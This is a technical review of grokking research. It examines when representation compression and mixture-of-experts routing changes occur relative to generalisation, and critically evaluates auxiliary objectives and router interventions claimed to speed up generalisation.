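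In one experiment, researchers trained a small feed-forward network on addition modulo 59, holding its weight norm at one of several fixed values. At two neighbouring values, the effective rank at grokking was 46 and 48, which suggests almost identical solutions. After long training, it was 42 in the first network and 12 in the second, and only the second had fully generalised.

The same overstatement appeared with ordinary weight decay and on a parity task, where the median rank was 23 at grokking and later fell to 3. In some runs the rank settled after grokking and then fell again much later, so it may still fall even after a long plateau.

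The study dates compression to the first step after grokking at which 90% of the remaining fall is complete. The reported lag of about 17,000–18,000 steps is therefore positive by definition, and only its length is informative. Varying that threshold from 80% to 95% changed the lag from 0.65 to 1.46 times the time to grok.

The same study also measured how much of the total fall in rank, counted from the start of training, was complete at grokking. This measure does not determine the result in advance. The share was 87% in a plain transformer and 25% when LayerNorm, a step that rescales the network's internal vectors, was added. Dating compression to the halfway point of the fall in rank would therefore place it before grokking in the first network and after it in the second. The comparison used few seeds, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

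The order can also differ between tasks. Xu measured how strongly the weights' path through training was confined to a single direction. This confinement weakened before grokking in the bracket and modular arithmetic tasks, but after grokking in SCAN.

### Does routing change first?

No published study seems to have recorded expert choices at short intervals, over several seeds, in a mixture-of-experts network that groks. It is therefore an open question whether routing changes before, during or after generalisation.

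Smithline and Mascioli's small transformer would suit such a study because it grokked modular addition on all five seeds. It also grokked on four of five seeds with its router frozen at random starting weights, so the router cannot have learned before the model generalised in those four runs. The tokens' routes could still have changed, because the vectors that the frozen router scored kept changing.

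Li and colleagues' ten OLMoE checkpoints are too far apart to show whether internal changes come before generalisation. Most of the leads reported for small networks are shorter than 5,000 steps, and even a 5,000-step lead would take up about 4% of the interval between two checkpoints, so both changes would usually fall within the same interval.

OLMoE's pathway distance and benchmark scores both changed gradually over hundreds of thousands of steps. Even if the two changes first appeared at different checkpoints under the chosen thresholds, other thresholds could reverse their order, as in the invented example above. These results also come from a single training run, so they cannot show whether the order is the same for other seeds.

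When two curves both move steadily, shifting one against the other does not help identify which leads. For example, the correlation between the numbers from 1 to 5 and their squares hardly changes after a shift of one place in either direction.

Correlations from so few points can also change greatly with more data. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, one correlation between the weight norm and the time of compression fell from 0.95 with five norm settings to 0.29 with nine.

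An earlier version of *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from random to structured routing as triggering better generalisation. The OLMoE correlations do not support that causal claim, because they would look much the same if generalisation came first, or if better features in the network changed both the routing and the answers.

Routing may well turn out to stabilise long before a model generalises, but this would be no more informative than the fact that memorisation comes first, since routers also settle early in overfitted models. In Jha and colleagues' models, the variety of expert combinations rose slightly when the training text was repeated more, so greater variety would not reliably indicate generalisation either.

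Better data would be easy to collect. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible pairs, so recording the top expert for every pair at 400 checkpoints would take about five million entries per run, or a few megabytes. With 20 or more seeds, and some runs that cannot generalise because their training labels are random, researchers could test whether routing changes before test accuracy rises and whether it predicts grokking better than memorisation time does.

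## Can an auxiliary objective bring generalisation forward?

An auxiliary objective can make a small network generalise sooner, but several of the largest reported speed-ups are hard to attribute to the objective. They come partly from comparisons with slow baselines, or from changes in weight size that researchers could have made without the objective. Most of this work uses small networks without a router, so it does not show what a loss on the router would do.

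### What a fair test needs

The general form is

L = L_task + λ L_aux

where L_task is the main training loss, L_aux measures how far the network is from the chosen property, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. Each training step follows the slope of the sum, ∇L_task + λ∇L_aux. After memorisation the first part is close to zero, so the second can dominate even when λ is small. If the task slope has shrunk to 0.001 and the auxiliary slope is 0.1, a λ of 0.1 makes the auxiliary part ten times as large. The extra term can therefore keep moving the weights while test accuracy is flat, in a useful direction or a harmful one.

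The simplest auxiliary objective is half the squared norm of the weights. Its gradient is the weight vector, so in plain gradient descent it has the same effect as weight decay. Any new objective therefore has to beat well-chosen weight decay. In one of Manir and Rupa's four-layer feed-forward networks, the average delay fell from 220,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.0001 to 25,333 at 0.001, but at 0.002 the network could not fit its training data. A new objective could cut the delay eightfold compared with the 0.0001 setting and still be no better than weight decay at 0.001.

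Because the time to generalise varies so much between seeds, a fair test is to train a model with and without the objective on each seed and compare the two times.

The delay between memorisation and generalisation can shrink even when the network generalises no sooner. Suppose a method postpones memorisation from step 1,000 to step 10,000 but leaves generalisation at step 33,000. The delay falls from 32,000 steps to 23,000. Researchers should therefore report both the delay and the step at which test accuracy crosses its threshold.

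Runs that never generalise must count as well. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) report one average that counts a failed run as 50,000 epochs, the full training budget. In one setting, nine of the ten runs generalised, after 911 epochs on average. Including the failed run raises the average to 5,820 epochs.

A method that reduces the number of training steps can still take longer overall. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tried adversarial training, which perturbs the inputs as the network learns. It cut the number of steps by a factor of 1.32 but increased the total time by a factor of 1.92, so each step must have taken about 2.5 times as long.

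Finally, an extra loss can have side effects, such as inflating the weights. A placebo objective has the same form and uses the same amount of compute, but lacks the content that supposedly matters. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tests a regulariser built on a second network, which learns from the main network's representations at selected steps. One control replaces the second network with a random one that never learns, another lets it learn at every step, and a third uses weight decay alone. This design can separate the effect of selective learning from the effect of attaching a second network. However, it uses a single weight decay of 0.03, so it can't show whether weight decay alone would do as well at a better-chosen value.

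### Telling the network which examples belong together

The most thorough placebo test comes from Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs, with a contrastive loss as the auxiliary objective. A contrastive loss sorts the training examples into groups. It rewards the network for giving members of the same group similar internal vectors and members of different groups dissimilar ones. For example i, the loss is

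−(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [exp(zᵢ·z_q/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ)]

Here P(i) is the set of other examples in i's group. The outer sum covers every q in that set, and the inner sum covers every example a except i. Each z is an internal vector scaled to length 1, so zᵢ·z_q is the cosine of the angle between zᵢ and z_q. The constant τ is 0.1.

Suppose there are only two other examples, one from i's group and one from another group. The loss is 0.02 if their cosines with i are 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, and 4.02 if those values are swapped.

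Howe kept the formula the same and changed only the groups.

- In the true structure, a group contains pairs with the same sum. (60, 50) and (3, 10) belong together because both give 13.
- In the sibling structure, a group contains pairs with the same difference. (60, 50) now belongs with (13, 3), because both give 10, although their sums differ.
- In the shuffled structure, the groups are random but have the same sizes as the true ones.

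As a side effect, the contrastive loss with the true-structure prior raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. In a further control, Howe repeated these runs with only the ordinary loss, rescaling the weights at every step to match the norm from the original run.

Each run had 50,000 epochs, and a run counted as generalising once it held at least 95% test accuracy for three evaluations in a row. The third column compares each run with a normally trained run using the same seed, so values below 1 mean faster generalisation.

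| Condition | Runs that generalised | Median time relative to baseline | Fastest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 of 10 | 1 | 5,500 |
| True structure, λ = 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 1.17 | 5,100 |
| True structure, λ = 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 1.22 | 2,850 |
| True structure, λ = 1.0 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Sibling structure | 14 of 15 | 1.25 | 12,950 |
| Shuffled structure | 0 of 20 | at least 2.2 | none |
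| Norm-matched | 0 of 15 | at least 2.2 | none |

The largest speed-up was 2.75 times, from 5,500 epochs to 2,000, on the seed that was also the fastest without the prior. At the same prior strength, the median speed-up was 1.25 times, and two of the ten seeds did not generalise within the training budget. At the two lower strengths, the median run was slower than its baseline. Across all three strengths, 8 of 30 runs did not generalise within the budget, although the baseline did on every seed. Those 8 runs may have just needed more training, since their test accuracy was still rising slowly.

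The contrastive loss also made each epoch take about 1.5 times as long. In wall-clock time, the median run at λ = 1.0 was therefore about 20% slower than its baseline, but the best run was about 1.8 times faster.

### What the controls rule out

The shuffled groups show that the effect of a contrastive loss depends on the grouping it uses. The true and shuffled versions both changed the geometry of the vectors and kept the network's scores from becoming extreme, yet no shuffled run generalised. But the shuffled loss also hinders learning the rule, because a network can satisfy random groups only by memorising them. At λ = 1.0 it delayed even memorisation to between 10,000 and 15,000 epochs. The difference between the 22 of 30 runs that generalised with the true groups and the 0 of 20 with shuffled groups therefore shows mainly that a harmful grouping can block generalisation. The evidence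 that the true grouping speeds up generalisation must come from the comparison with the baseline, where it is much weaker.

The sibling groups show that not every learnable grouping speeds up generalisation. Grouping by difference requires the same waves in a and b as addition does, but combines them differently. With this grouping, generalisation was almost as reliable as before, but the median run took 25% longer.

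Learnable groups can also block generalisation. A companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), grouped pairs by the size of their numbers, so that (60, 50) belonged with (63, 58). A network can learn these groups easily, but not from the waves used for addition. Only 1 of 15 runs generalised. The grouping evidently has to be compatible with the features the rule needs.

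The norm-matched runs rule out the larger weights as the source of the speed-up. Without the contrastive loss, the same norms saturated the softmax and no run generalised, not even the one matched to a true-structure run that had generalised in 9,800 epochs, twice as fast as its baseline.

None of the controls removes the advantage of knowing the task. The true groups are the answers, so the prior encodes whether any two training pairs have the same sum. The training labels already contain that information, but the researcher has added the judgement that the network should organise its vectors by it. That judgement is right for addition, but nobody could be sure of it for an unfamiliar task. Howe also acknowledges that large-scale training does not supply such groupings cleanly. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether slow-forming representations cause the delay than as a training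 method.

### A weaker hint, and a shorter one

A network can benefit from much less information. The companion paper also tests a prior that groups only mirrored pairs, such as (3, 8) with (8, 3). Forming these groups requires no answers, and only 31% of the training pairs had their mirror image in the training set. All 15 runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. The prior still relies on knowing that order does not matter in this task, and the same grouping would be wrong for subtraction.

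This result is stronger than the one for the true groups, which is surprising because mirrored pairs are a small sample of the pairs with equal sums. Howe suggests that a sparse prior puts less pressure on the rest of the network. The weight norm peaked at a median of 103 with mirrored pairs and 130 with the true groups, compared with about 57 in the baseline.

Timing mattered as well. Howe applied the true-structure prior at λ = 1.0 for only part of training.

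| Epochs with the prior | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 of 10 | 1.25 |
| 0–2,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.7 |
| 0–5,000 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 |
| 2,000–10,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.9 |

Applying the prior briefly worked better than applying it for longer, and for a given duration it worked better early in training than late. Howe notes that 2,000 epochs is only 4% of the budget, so the extra computation is small. That percentage understates the overhead for a fast run. A network that generalised at 2.7 times the baseline's median speed would do so at around epoch 7,400, so the prior would be active for about a quarter of its training. Most of the speed-up would remain even after counting the extra computation.

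### A speed-up that belonged to the weight norm

Howe suspected that the inflated weights had caused some runs to stall, and tested this by holding the weight norm at 45 while the true-structure prior was active. All ten runs then generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the baseline's speed. Taken alone, this result suggests that the prior greatly speeds up generalisation.

The companion paper adds the missing control: training at the same fixed norm without the prior. At a norm of about 45, ordinary training generalised just as fast, so the speed came from the norm. Howe states this plainly, correcting the first paper's emphasis.

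The prior made training more tolerant of a badly chosen norm. Each increase of 10 in the norm made ordinary training about 31 times slower, but slowed training with the prior by a factor of only 1.22. This is useful when the best norm isn't known in advance, although each point on the curve has only three seeds. Below a norm of roughly 35 to 40, the advantage reversed, and ordinary training generalised within hundreds of epochs while runs with the prior stalled. This appears to conflict with the claim in the paper's summary that ordinary training matches the prior's speed only at one exact norm.

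Adding a version of LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step, had a larger effect than the true-structure prior did at its best strength. It cut the baseline's median time from about 20,000 epochs to 6,250. Howe had left LayerNorm out because it would have made the norm-matched control hard to interpret. With LayerNorm, adding the unmodified prior reduced the number of runs that generalised from five of five to two of five.

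### GrokAlign

The objective in GrokAlign does not require anyone to know the rule. It penalises a network for being sensitive to its inputs. The Jacobian at an input x is a table of slopes, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each input value. GrokAlign adds the average size of this table to the loss:

L = L_task + (λ/m) Σ ‖J(xₚ)‖

where the sum covers the m training examples, J(xₚ) is the Jacobian at example p, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, the method uses an approximation of this size.

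In a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the Jacobian is (w₁, w₂), so the penalty acts on the weight norm. It would shrink a leftover weight that has no effect on the training outputs, much as weight decay does in Xu and colleagues' ridge regression. In a deep network, small weights and a small Jacobian are different things, and Walker and colleagues argue that penalising the Jacobian is more direct. They prove that when a network built from linear pieces without constant terms reaches the lowest loss possible under a limit on the Jacobian's size, each row of its Jacobian is a multiple of the input. They call this alignment and identify it as the cause of grokking.

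The main speed test used images of handwritten digits and ten seeds. With cross-entropy, networks trained with GrokAlign reached 85% test accuracy in 7.56 times fewer steps and 6.31 times less time according to the text, or 6.41 according to the table. With squared error, GrokAlign needed 1.69 times fewer steps and 1.46 times less time. These figures imply that each step took about 16–20% longer.

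Walker and colleagues also tested the opposite objective, which kept the Jacobian large. It prevented generalisation, which supports their view that a large Jacobian hindered generalisation in these networks. However, the networks started with deliberately enlarged weights, which is how researchers usually produce grokking on this dataset, and the weight decay stayed fixed. The result therefore does not show that GrokAlign would work better than ordinary initial weights or a better weight decay.

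GrokAlign did not speed up generalisation on modular addition when Walker and colleagues added it, at a single strength, to Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The network's embeddings did not concentrate on a few waves as they usually do, so the objective seems to have pushed the network towards a different solution. When the researchers froze the embedding and output matrices, which makes the usual solution harder to build, the network generalised earlier with GrokAlign than with weight decay.

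This weakens the claim that alignment is the general cause of grokking. It also agrees with Howe's results on groupings, in that an objective can help one kind of solution and do nothing for another.

### Geometric constraints work in combination

Another approach fixes the length of the network's internal vectors, so that only their direction can carry information. With the length fixed at 1, the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Yıldırım combined this constraint with several other changes to a transformer and reported much faster grokking. Hampton and colleagues examined the design to find out which changes mattered.

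Their main experiment used addition modulo 113 and tested all 16 combinations of four settings, with ten seeds each. The settings were the projection, normalised weights in the output layer, a tenfold increase in the scores, and weight decay. The table gives the number of runs that passed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs, and the average time of those runs.

| Normalised output weights | Score multiplier | Weight decay | Without projection | With projection |
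|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| No | 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10, 911 epochs |
| Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 1,240 epochs |
| No | 1 | 1 | 2 of 10, 44,100 epochs | 10 of 10, 4,500 epochs |
| No | 10 | 1 | 10 of 10, 21,900 epochs | 10 of 10, 2,760 epochs |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 10 of 10, 24,680 epochs | 10 of 10, 660 epochs |
| Yes | 10 | 1 | 10 of 10, 9,420 epochs | 10 of 10, 820 epochs |

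Projected networks generalised only with weight decay or normalised output weights. Unprojected networks could also generalise with weight decay, though more slowly. The published design switched weight decay off, but restoring it cut the average time to generalise from 1,240 epochs to 820.

The baseline, the fifth row without projection, is weak. Multiplying its scores by 10 raised the success rate from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. Nanda and colleagues' transformer learned the same task from the same share of the data, with the same weight decay, in about 10,000 epochs on all five seeds. One difference is that they used a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0006 for the baseline.

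It is fairer to compare the best result on each side. The fastest projected combination took 660 epochs, and the fastest unprojected one took 9,420, about 14 times as many. This is still a large gain, but it may not come from geometry, because projection also changes the size of the vectors entering the output layer, and Hampton and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

The gain was unreliable outside the original setting. The complete design generalised in 1 of 10 runs for subtraction modulo 113 and in none for addition modulo 59. It failed in every run with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, while baseline networks of those depths generalised in some runs. With two layers it was over ten times faster than the baseline, but only 20 of 25 runs were still above 95% at the end of training, against 23 of 25 for the baseline.

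Hampton and colleagues also tried the constraint as an auxiliary objective, adding the penalty λ(‖h‖ − 1)² on each vector h. None of the 80 runs, across eight penalty strengths, reached the threshold. This does not rule out softer constraints, since Tiwari and colleagues reported a speed-up of up to 6.3 times from a similar penalty with a different target length, applied at a different place in the network.

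*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) reports better results from an objective on the dimensionality of a network's representations. Networks grokked after an average of 7,000 steps, compared with 27,200 for the best weight decay tested. This is one of the more useful speed-up claims because it uses tuned weight decay as the baseline. But the weight-decay runs had a standard deviation of 43,900 steps, larger than their mean, so a few very slow runs may account for much of the gap. Medians for the same seeds would show whether they do.

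### Faster training without a new objective

Researchers can also leave the loss alone and change how the network follows its slope. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treat each weight's gradient as a signal that varies over training. They suggest that its fast variations lead to memorisation and its slow ones to generalisation. Their method adds an average of recent gradients to the current one:

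ĝ = g + λ · average(g)

Suppose a gradient alternates between 1.1 and −0.9, so it has a steady part of 0.1 and a fluctuation of 1 in either direction. With λ = 5, the method adds 0.5 to each value, giving 1.6 and −0.4. The steady part is now 0.6, six times larger, and the fluctuation is unchanged.

The paper's main claim is a speed-up of more than 50 times on multiplication modulo 97, achieved by combining the gradient filter with weight decay. The baseline, without weight decay, took 39,890 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The filter alone reduced this to 2,940 steps, a speed-up of 13.57 times. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 made training another 3.72 times faster, for a total speed-up of 50.49 times. The same weight decay without the filter made training unstable, so the two changes seem to help each other.

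The speedup in time was 20.5 times, smaller than the speedup in steps, because storing and averaging 100 past gradients made each step about 2.4 times slower. A later version keeps a single running average, which needs far less memory.

Other researchers have measured much smaller gains.

| Study | Task | Speed-up from Grokfast |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Multiplication modulo 97 | 13.57 times fewer steps, or 50.49 with added weight decay |
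| Lee and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Delay 22 times shorter |
| Howe | Addition modulo 97 | 1.2 to 2.3 times fewer epochs |
| Walker and colleagues | Handwritten digits, cross-entropy | None |
| Walker and colleagues | Handwritten digits, squared error | 1.08 times fewer steps |

Weight decay may explain part of the difference. Howe's baseline already had a weight decay of 1.0, which left less room for improvement. On handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues used a weight decay of 2.0 with the filter, while Walker and colleagues left theirs unchanged.

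Kazanskii found that Grokfast took 372,100 steps on average, nearly 14 times as many as the best weight decay. That test was not entirely fair to Grokfast either, because it averaged gradients over about 1,000 steps, while Lee and colleagues recommend at most about 100.

Combining methods can also hinder generalisation. When Howe added Grokfast at its usual strength to the true-structure prior, none of ten runs generalised, but five did at a tenth of that strength.

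*NeuralGrok* (2025) replaces the fixed filter with a small network that learns to transform the gradients. It trains this network to lower the loss on a separate part of the training data. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* uses a simpler method, ⊥Grad, which removes the part of the gradient that points along the existing weights. That part mainly rescales the weights. Networks trained with ⊥Grad grokked faster than those trained with tuned weight decay, and their training and test accuracy reached 100% almost together. ⊥Grad has no strength setting to tune. In the same test, increasing weight decay shortened the delay at first, but at a multiplier of 8 the network no longer generalised fully.

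### When the extra objective deserves the credit

Xu and colleagues conclude from their ridge-regression proofs that researchers can avoid grokking by choosing better settings, without fundamentally changing the model or the learning algorithm.

That conclusion goes too far for networks that have to learn their own features, because weight decay has an upper limit in practice. Too much weight decay kept Manir and Rupa's feed-forward network from fitting its training data and Ootani's small networks from grokking. If a network already uses its best weight decay and still generalises late, making it generalise sooner requires changing something else.

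If changing a setting speeds up generalisation as much as an auxiliary objective does, the objective is only making up for poor settings. The 8.6-fold gain with a fixed norm is a clear case, since ordinary training at the same norm was just as fast. The GrokAlign result on handwritten digits may be another, because the delay there came from oversized initial weights. Such an objective can still be useful if it works over a wide range of settings, as the true-structure prior did at higher norms.

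The evidence for a real gain is strongest when the auxiliary objective adds information that the main loss lacks. The clearest example is mirrored pairs, which add the fact that order does not matter. They made generalisation faster on a typical seed without making it less reliable. But Howe tested them against a single weight decay of 1.0 in a network without LayerNorm, and LayerNorm alone gave about a threefold speed-up. It is unknown whether mirrored pairs would still help in a network with LayerNorm and a tuned weight decay.

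## Does changing the routing change when a model generalises?

One small mixture-of-experts transformer grokked modular addition about three times sooner with a learned router than with a frozen random one. That experiment does not show whether stable routing helps. Most other work on routing measures how fast the loss falls or how good the finished model is, not how long generalisation lags behind memorisation.

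### Learned and random routers on modular addition

Smithline and Mascioli trained their four-expert transformer, which sends each token to one expert, on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the pairs for training, set weight decay to 1, and trained for up to 40,000 epochs. They also trained dense networks with nearly the same number of weights, so each expert had a quarter as many neurons as a dense feed-forward layer. For comparison, they froze the router at its random starting weights and trained everything else.

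The table counts a run as grokked if it reached 99% test accuracy. The times leave out runs that did not.

| Network | Runs that grokked | Typical time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| Learned router, larger sample | 20 of 20 | 8,400 |
| Frozen random router | 4 of 5 | 27,500 |
| Learned router, two experts per token | 0 of 5 | none |
| Dense | 12 of 20 | 26,300 |
| Dense, as narrow as one expert | 4 of 5 | 30,000 |

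In the five-seed comparison, every run with the learned router grokked by about epoch 10,000, and no run with the frozen router did so before about epoch 25,000. If the type of router made no difference, two groups of five runs would separate this cleanly only about once in 126 experiments. (The paper's main text puts the frozen router at about 33,000 epochs, but its more detailed appendix gives a median of 27,500 and a mean of 30,000.)

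Smithline and Mascioli attribute the advantage over dense networks to sparse partitioning, in which different inputs pass through different experts. They point out that the narrow dense network, which has no partitioning, was slow to generalise. But the network with the frozen router also partitions its inputs, and it was about as slow as either dense network. Partitioning alone therefore does not seem to be enough for the speed-up, which appears to need a router that learns.

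Alternatively, the frozen router may have sent most pairs to a single expert. The network would then have worked much like the narrow dense one, which would explain the similar times. Counting the pairs that reach each expert would show whether this happened.

With two experts per token, none of the five runs grokked within the budget. Smithline and Mascioli describe this as losing the advantage of sparse routing, but it is worse than the result for dense networks, which grokked in 60% of runs. If the two-expert networks grokked at the same rate, all five runs would fail only about 1% of the time.

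The type of router changed the time to grok, and possibly the success rate, but made no detectable difference to how the trained networks divided the work between attention and the experts. On modular addition, Smithline and Mascioli found no relation between the expert the learned router chose and the structure of the input, so the router did not need to sort the inputs in any recognisable way.

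That effect disappeared when the experts used gated linear units, which multiply two transformed copies of the input together. The advantage over dense networks also varied with the length of the internal vectors. At length 64, the mixture-of-experts networks took 11,900 epochs on average and the dense ones took 12,600. At length 256, the averages were 7,500 and 20,500.

Other changes speed up generalisation at least as much as adding a learned router. Dropout of 0.3 cut the median to about 2,100 epochs. Nanda and colleagues' dense transformer needed about 10,000 epochs on the same task, with the same share of the data, learning rate and weight decay. Smithline and Mascioli's dense baseline was therefore slow, which may explain part of the apparent gain from routing.

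### Frozen weights do not freeze the routes

A token can change experts even when the router is frozen, because training the rest of the network keeps changing the token's vector. Suppose the router scores expert 1 by the first entry of that vector and expert 2 by the second. A token with the vector (0.6, 0.5) goes to expert 1. If training moves the vector to (0.5, 0.6), the token goes to expert 2.

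In Smithline and Mascioli's network, the vectors come from the embeddings and the attention step, which both kept learning. A learned router can adjust its weights as the vectors change, so it may even have been more stable than the fixed router. The experiment compares a learned router with a fixed one, but the difference in their stability is unknown.

| Set-up | Router's weights | Router's input | Can a token change experts? |
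|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | Change | Changes | Yes |
| Frozen random router | Fixed | Changes | Yes |
| Routes fixed in advance | Fixed | Fixed | No |

### Routes copied from a trained model

*Grouter* tests language models whose routes are fixed in advance. The researchers trained a small network to copy the expert choices in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly released 30-billion-parameter language model. They then froze this network and used it to route tokens in new models. The frozen network reads the text rather than the new model's internal vectors, so a given passage always uses the same experts.

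All layers of the new model share these routes. If the new model has fewer experts than the old one, the method merges experts that the copy often chooses together. A short round of training with a load-balancing loss then spreads the load more evenly across the experts.

The researchers copied the first mixture-of-experts layer because they expected it to be the most stable. They reasoned that routing changes in early layers grow larger in later ones. But OLMoE's first layer was the slowest to settle.

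In the main test, a model with 550 million parameters trained on up to 30 billion tokens. With the copied routes, it reached the baseline's validation loss using 23.3% as much data. After the same amount of data, its loss was up to 0.85 lower than the baseline's.

Training also processed 33.5% more tokens per second on one machine, 19.3% more on two and 15.5% more on four. The speedup came from knowing the routes in advance, which let the researchers place experts and text so that less data moved between processors.

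These savings do not count the training of the original model. The new model also benefits indirectly from what the original learned about grouping text.

According to the conference's lay summary of *Grouter*, the method works because each expert receives consistent and relevant data from the start. Routing stability measures consistency but not relevance. Hash routing is equally consistent because it assigns tokens by a fixed rule, but it doesn't copy its routes from a trained model. Gradients still fluctuated sharply with hash routing but not with copied routes, so fixing the routes was not enough to make training stable.

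Another experiment shows that experts come to depend on their usual tokens. Randomising the expert choices after 1,000 steps did little harm to training, but doing so later caused spikes in the loss. Changing the routes can therefore damage a trained model, but the experiment does not show that keeping them fixed earlier would make the model generalise sooner.

Leaked answers could also have made the fall in loss larger, and this needs to be checked. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, but the copied router is a transformer encoder, a type of network that usually lets each position use later positions too. If this one does, the choice of expert for a token could carry information about the next token, which the model is supposed to predict.

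In a longer run, the loss was 1.763 with copied routes and 2.740 without, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 17% and 6% for the right token. Despite this very large difference, the average gain on six benchmarks was only 2.8 points. That pattern would fit a leak of information about later tokens, though it does not prove one. Repeating the comparison with a router that cannot see later tokens would show whether there was a leak.

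Even if the gains are real, they concern how much data a model needs to reach a given loss. *Grouter* does not compare when a model fits its training examples with when it generalises.

### Losses on the router

Researchers have also tried to improve routing with auxiliary objectives. These objectives reward different properties, but none directly rewards keeping a token with the same expert.

| Objective | What it rewards | Outcome measured | Delay after memorisation measured? |
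|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Even use of experts | Time to 99% test accuracy on modular addition | No |
| z-loss | Moderate router scores | Loss on unseen text, together with load balancing | No |
| Expert-router coupling | A match between the router's weights and the experts' responses | Benchmark scores | No |
| Routing manifold alignment | Similar routes for similar inputs | Benchmark scores | No |
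| Utility and rank losses | Accurate estimates of which tokens need more computation | Loss, and steps to reach set loss levels | No |

#### Load balancing and z-loss

Smithline and Mascioli varied the strength of the load-balancing loss in their modular-addition network, using 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The networks that grokked did so after about 10,000–12,000 epochs at every strength. All five seeds succeeded at 0.01 and above, while one in five failed at lower strengths. They conclude that load balancing affects whether a network groks but not when. The timing was fairly consistent, but a difference of one run in five is too small to establish an effect on the success rate.

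They also trained a network with one expert and the same loss, and it did not grok sooner. We can learn little about load balancing from this control, because with one expert f₁ and P₁ are always 1, so the penalty is constant and cannot change the weights.

The z-loss, a term in OLMoE's training loss, discourages very large router scores. *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (Lin, 2026) groups it with load balancing as a way to stabilise router training and prevent collapse. In the *Grouter* experiments, combining the z-loss with load balancing gave the strongest conventional baseline. Dhir and colleagues argue that large scores can make a router's gradient vanish. If so, the z-loss might keep a router adaptable for longer, but whether that would help a network grok is unknown.

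#### Matching routers to experts

A router gets information about what its experts have learned only indirectly, from how the loss changes when it sends them tokens. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026) add a more direct connection in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*.

They treat the router's weights for expert i as a typical token for that expert. After adding a little noise, they pass this artificial token through the first part of every expert. Let Mᵢⱼ be the strength of expert j's response to expert i's token. With n experts, the loss is

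L = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [max(Mᵢⱼ − αMᵢᵢ, 0) + max(Mⱼᵢ − αMᵢᵢ, 0)]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how clearly an expert's response to its own token must exceed the others. A smaller α is stricter.

Suppose there are two experts and α is 1. Expert 1 responds to its own token with strength 2.0 and to expert 2's token with strength 1.0. Expert 2 responds to its own token with strength 3.0 and to expert 1's token with strength 2.5, which is 0.5 more than expert 1's response to that token. This excess is the only violation, so the loss is 0.5/4, or 0.125.

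Lv and colleagues tested the loss on language models with 3 billion and 15 billion parameters. The larger model's scores rose on all eight benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.2 points and about 1.3 on average. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 63.2% to 64.6%. The extra term slowed training by less than 1%.

In the smaller model, every value of α that the researchers tried beat the baseline, but performance declined when the constraint that made the experts more distinct became too strict. These results support a modest gain in final quality, but they do not show whether the models generalised sooner after fitting their training data.

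#### Similar routes for similar inputs

The objective closest to the order seen in OLMoE comes from Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Their method, RoMA, encourages similar questions to use similar experts. A separate language model first converts each question into a vector that represents its meaning. For each question i, the method finds similar questions that the mixture-of-experts model already answers correctly. It then adds

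Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

to the loss, where rᵢ lists the router's weights for question i and Wᵢⱼ gives more influence to more similar questions. If two experts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for one question and 0.5 and 0.5 for its only neighbour, the penalty is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. It disappears when the weights match.

The researchers applied RoMA to three language models that were already trained, and trained only their routers. The experts stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from using them differently. The table shows two results for DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion parameters.

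| Version | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.2% | 62.2% |
| Router trained without the extra term | 49.3% | 64.8% |
| Router trained with RoMA | 56.8% | 67.4% |

The mathematics result is useful because the 49,000 training examples contained no mathematics. OLMoE's MMLU score also rose, from 57.8% to 69.0%. The model therefore answered new questions better when it routed related questions more similarly. Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the correlations between pathway distance and accuracy in OLMoE.

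RoMA's gain may not come from matching similar questions. RoMA copies routes only from questions that the model answered correctly, so it also supplies information about which routes work. A useful control would pull each question's route towards that of a random correctly answered question. If that worked equally well, matching similar questions would not matter.

Li and colleagues also report that the best possible routing would raise DeepSeekMoE's MMLU score to 63.8%. They find this routing separately for each question, using the right answer. A router that sees only the question could not be expected to match it, so 63.8% overstates what a real router could achieve.

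RoMA can change how well a model generalises, but because it starts after the main training has finished, it cannot show whether similar routes would have made the model generalise earlier in that training.

#### A router loss that slowed learning

Lin studied a simpler routing choice. At some layers, a small controller sent half of the tokens through the full feed-forward network and the other half through one that used less compute. The whole model had 157.5 million parameters, but Lin trained only the controller and its related parts.

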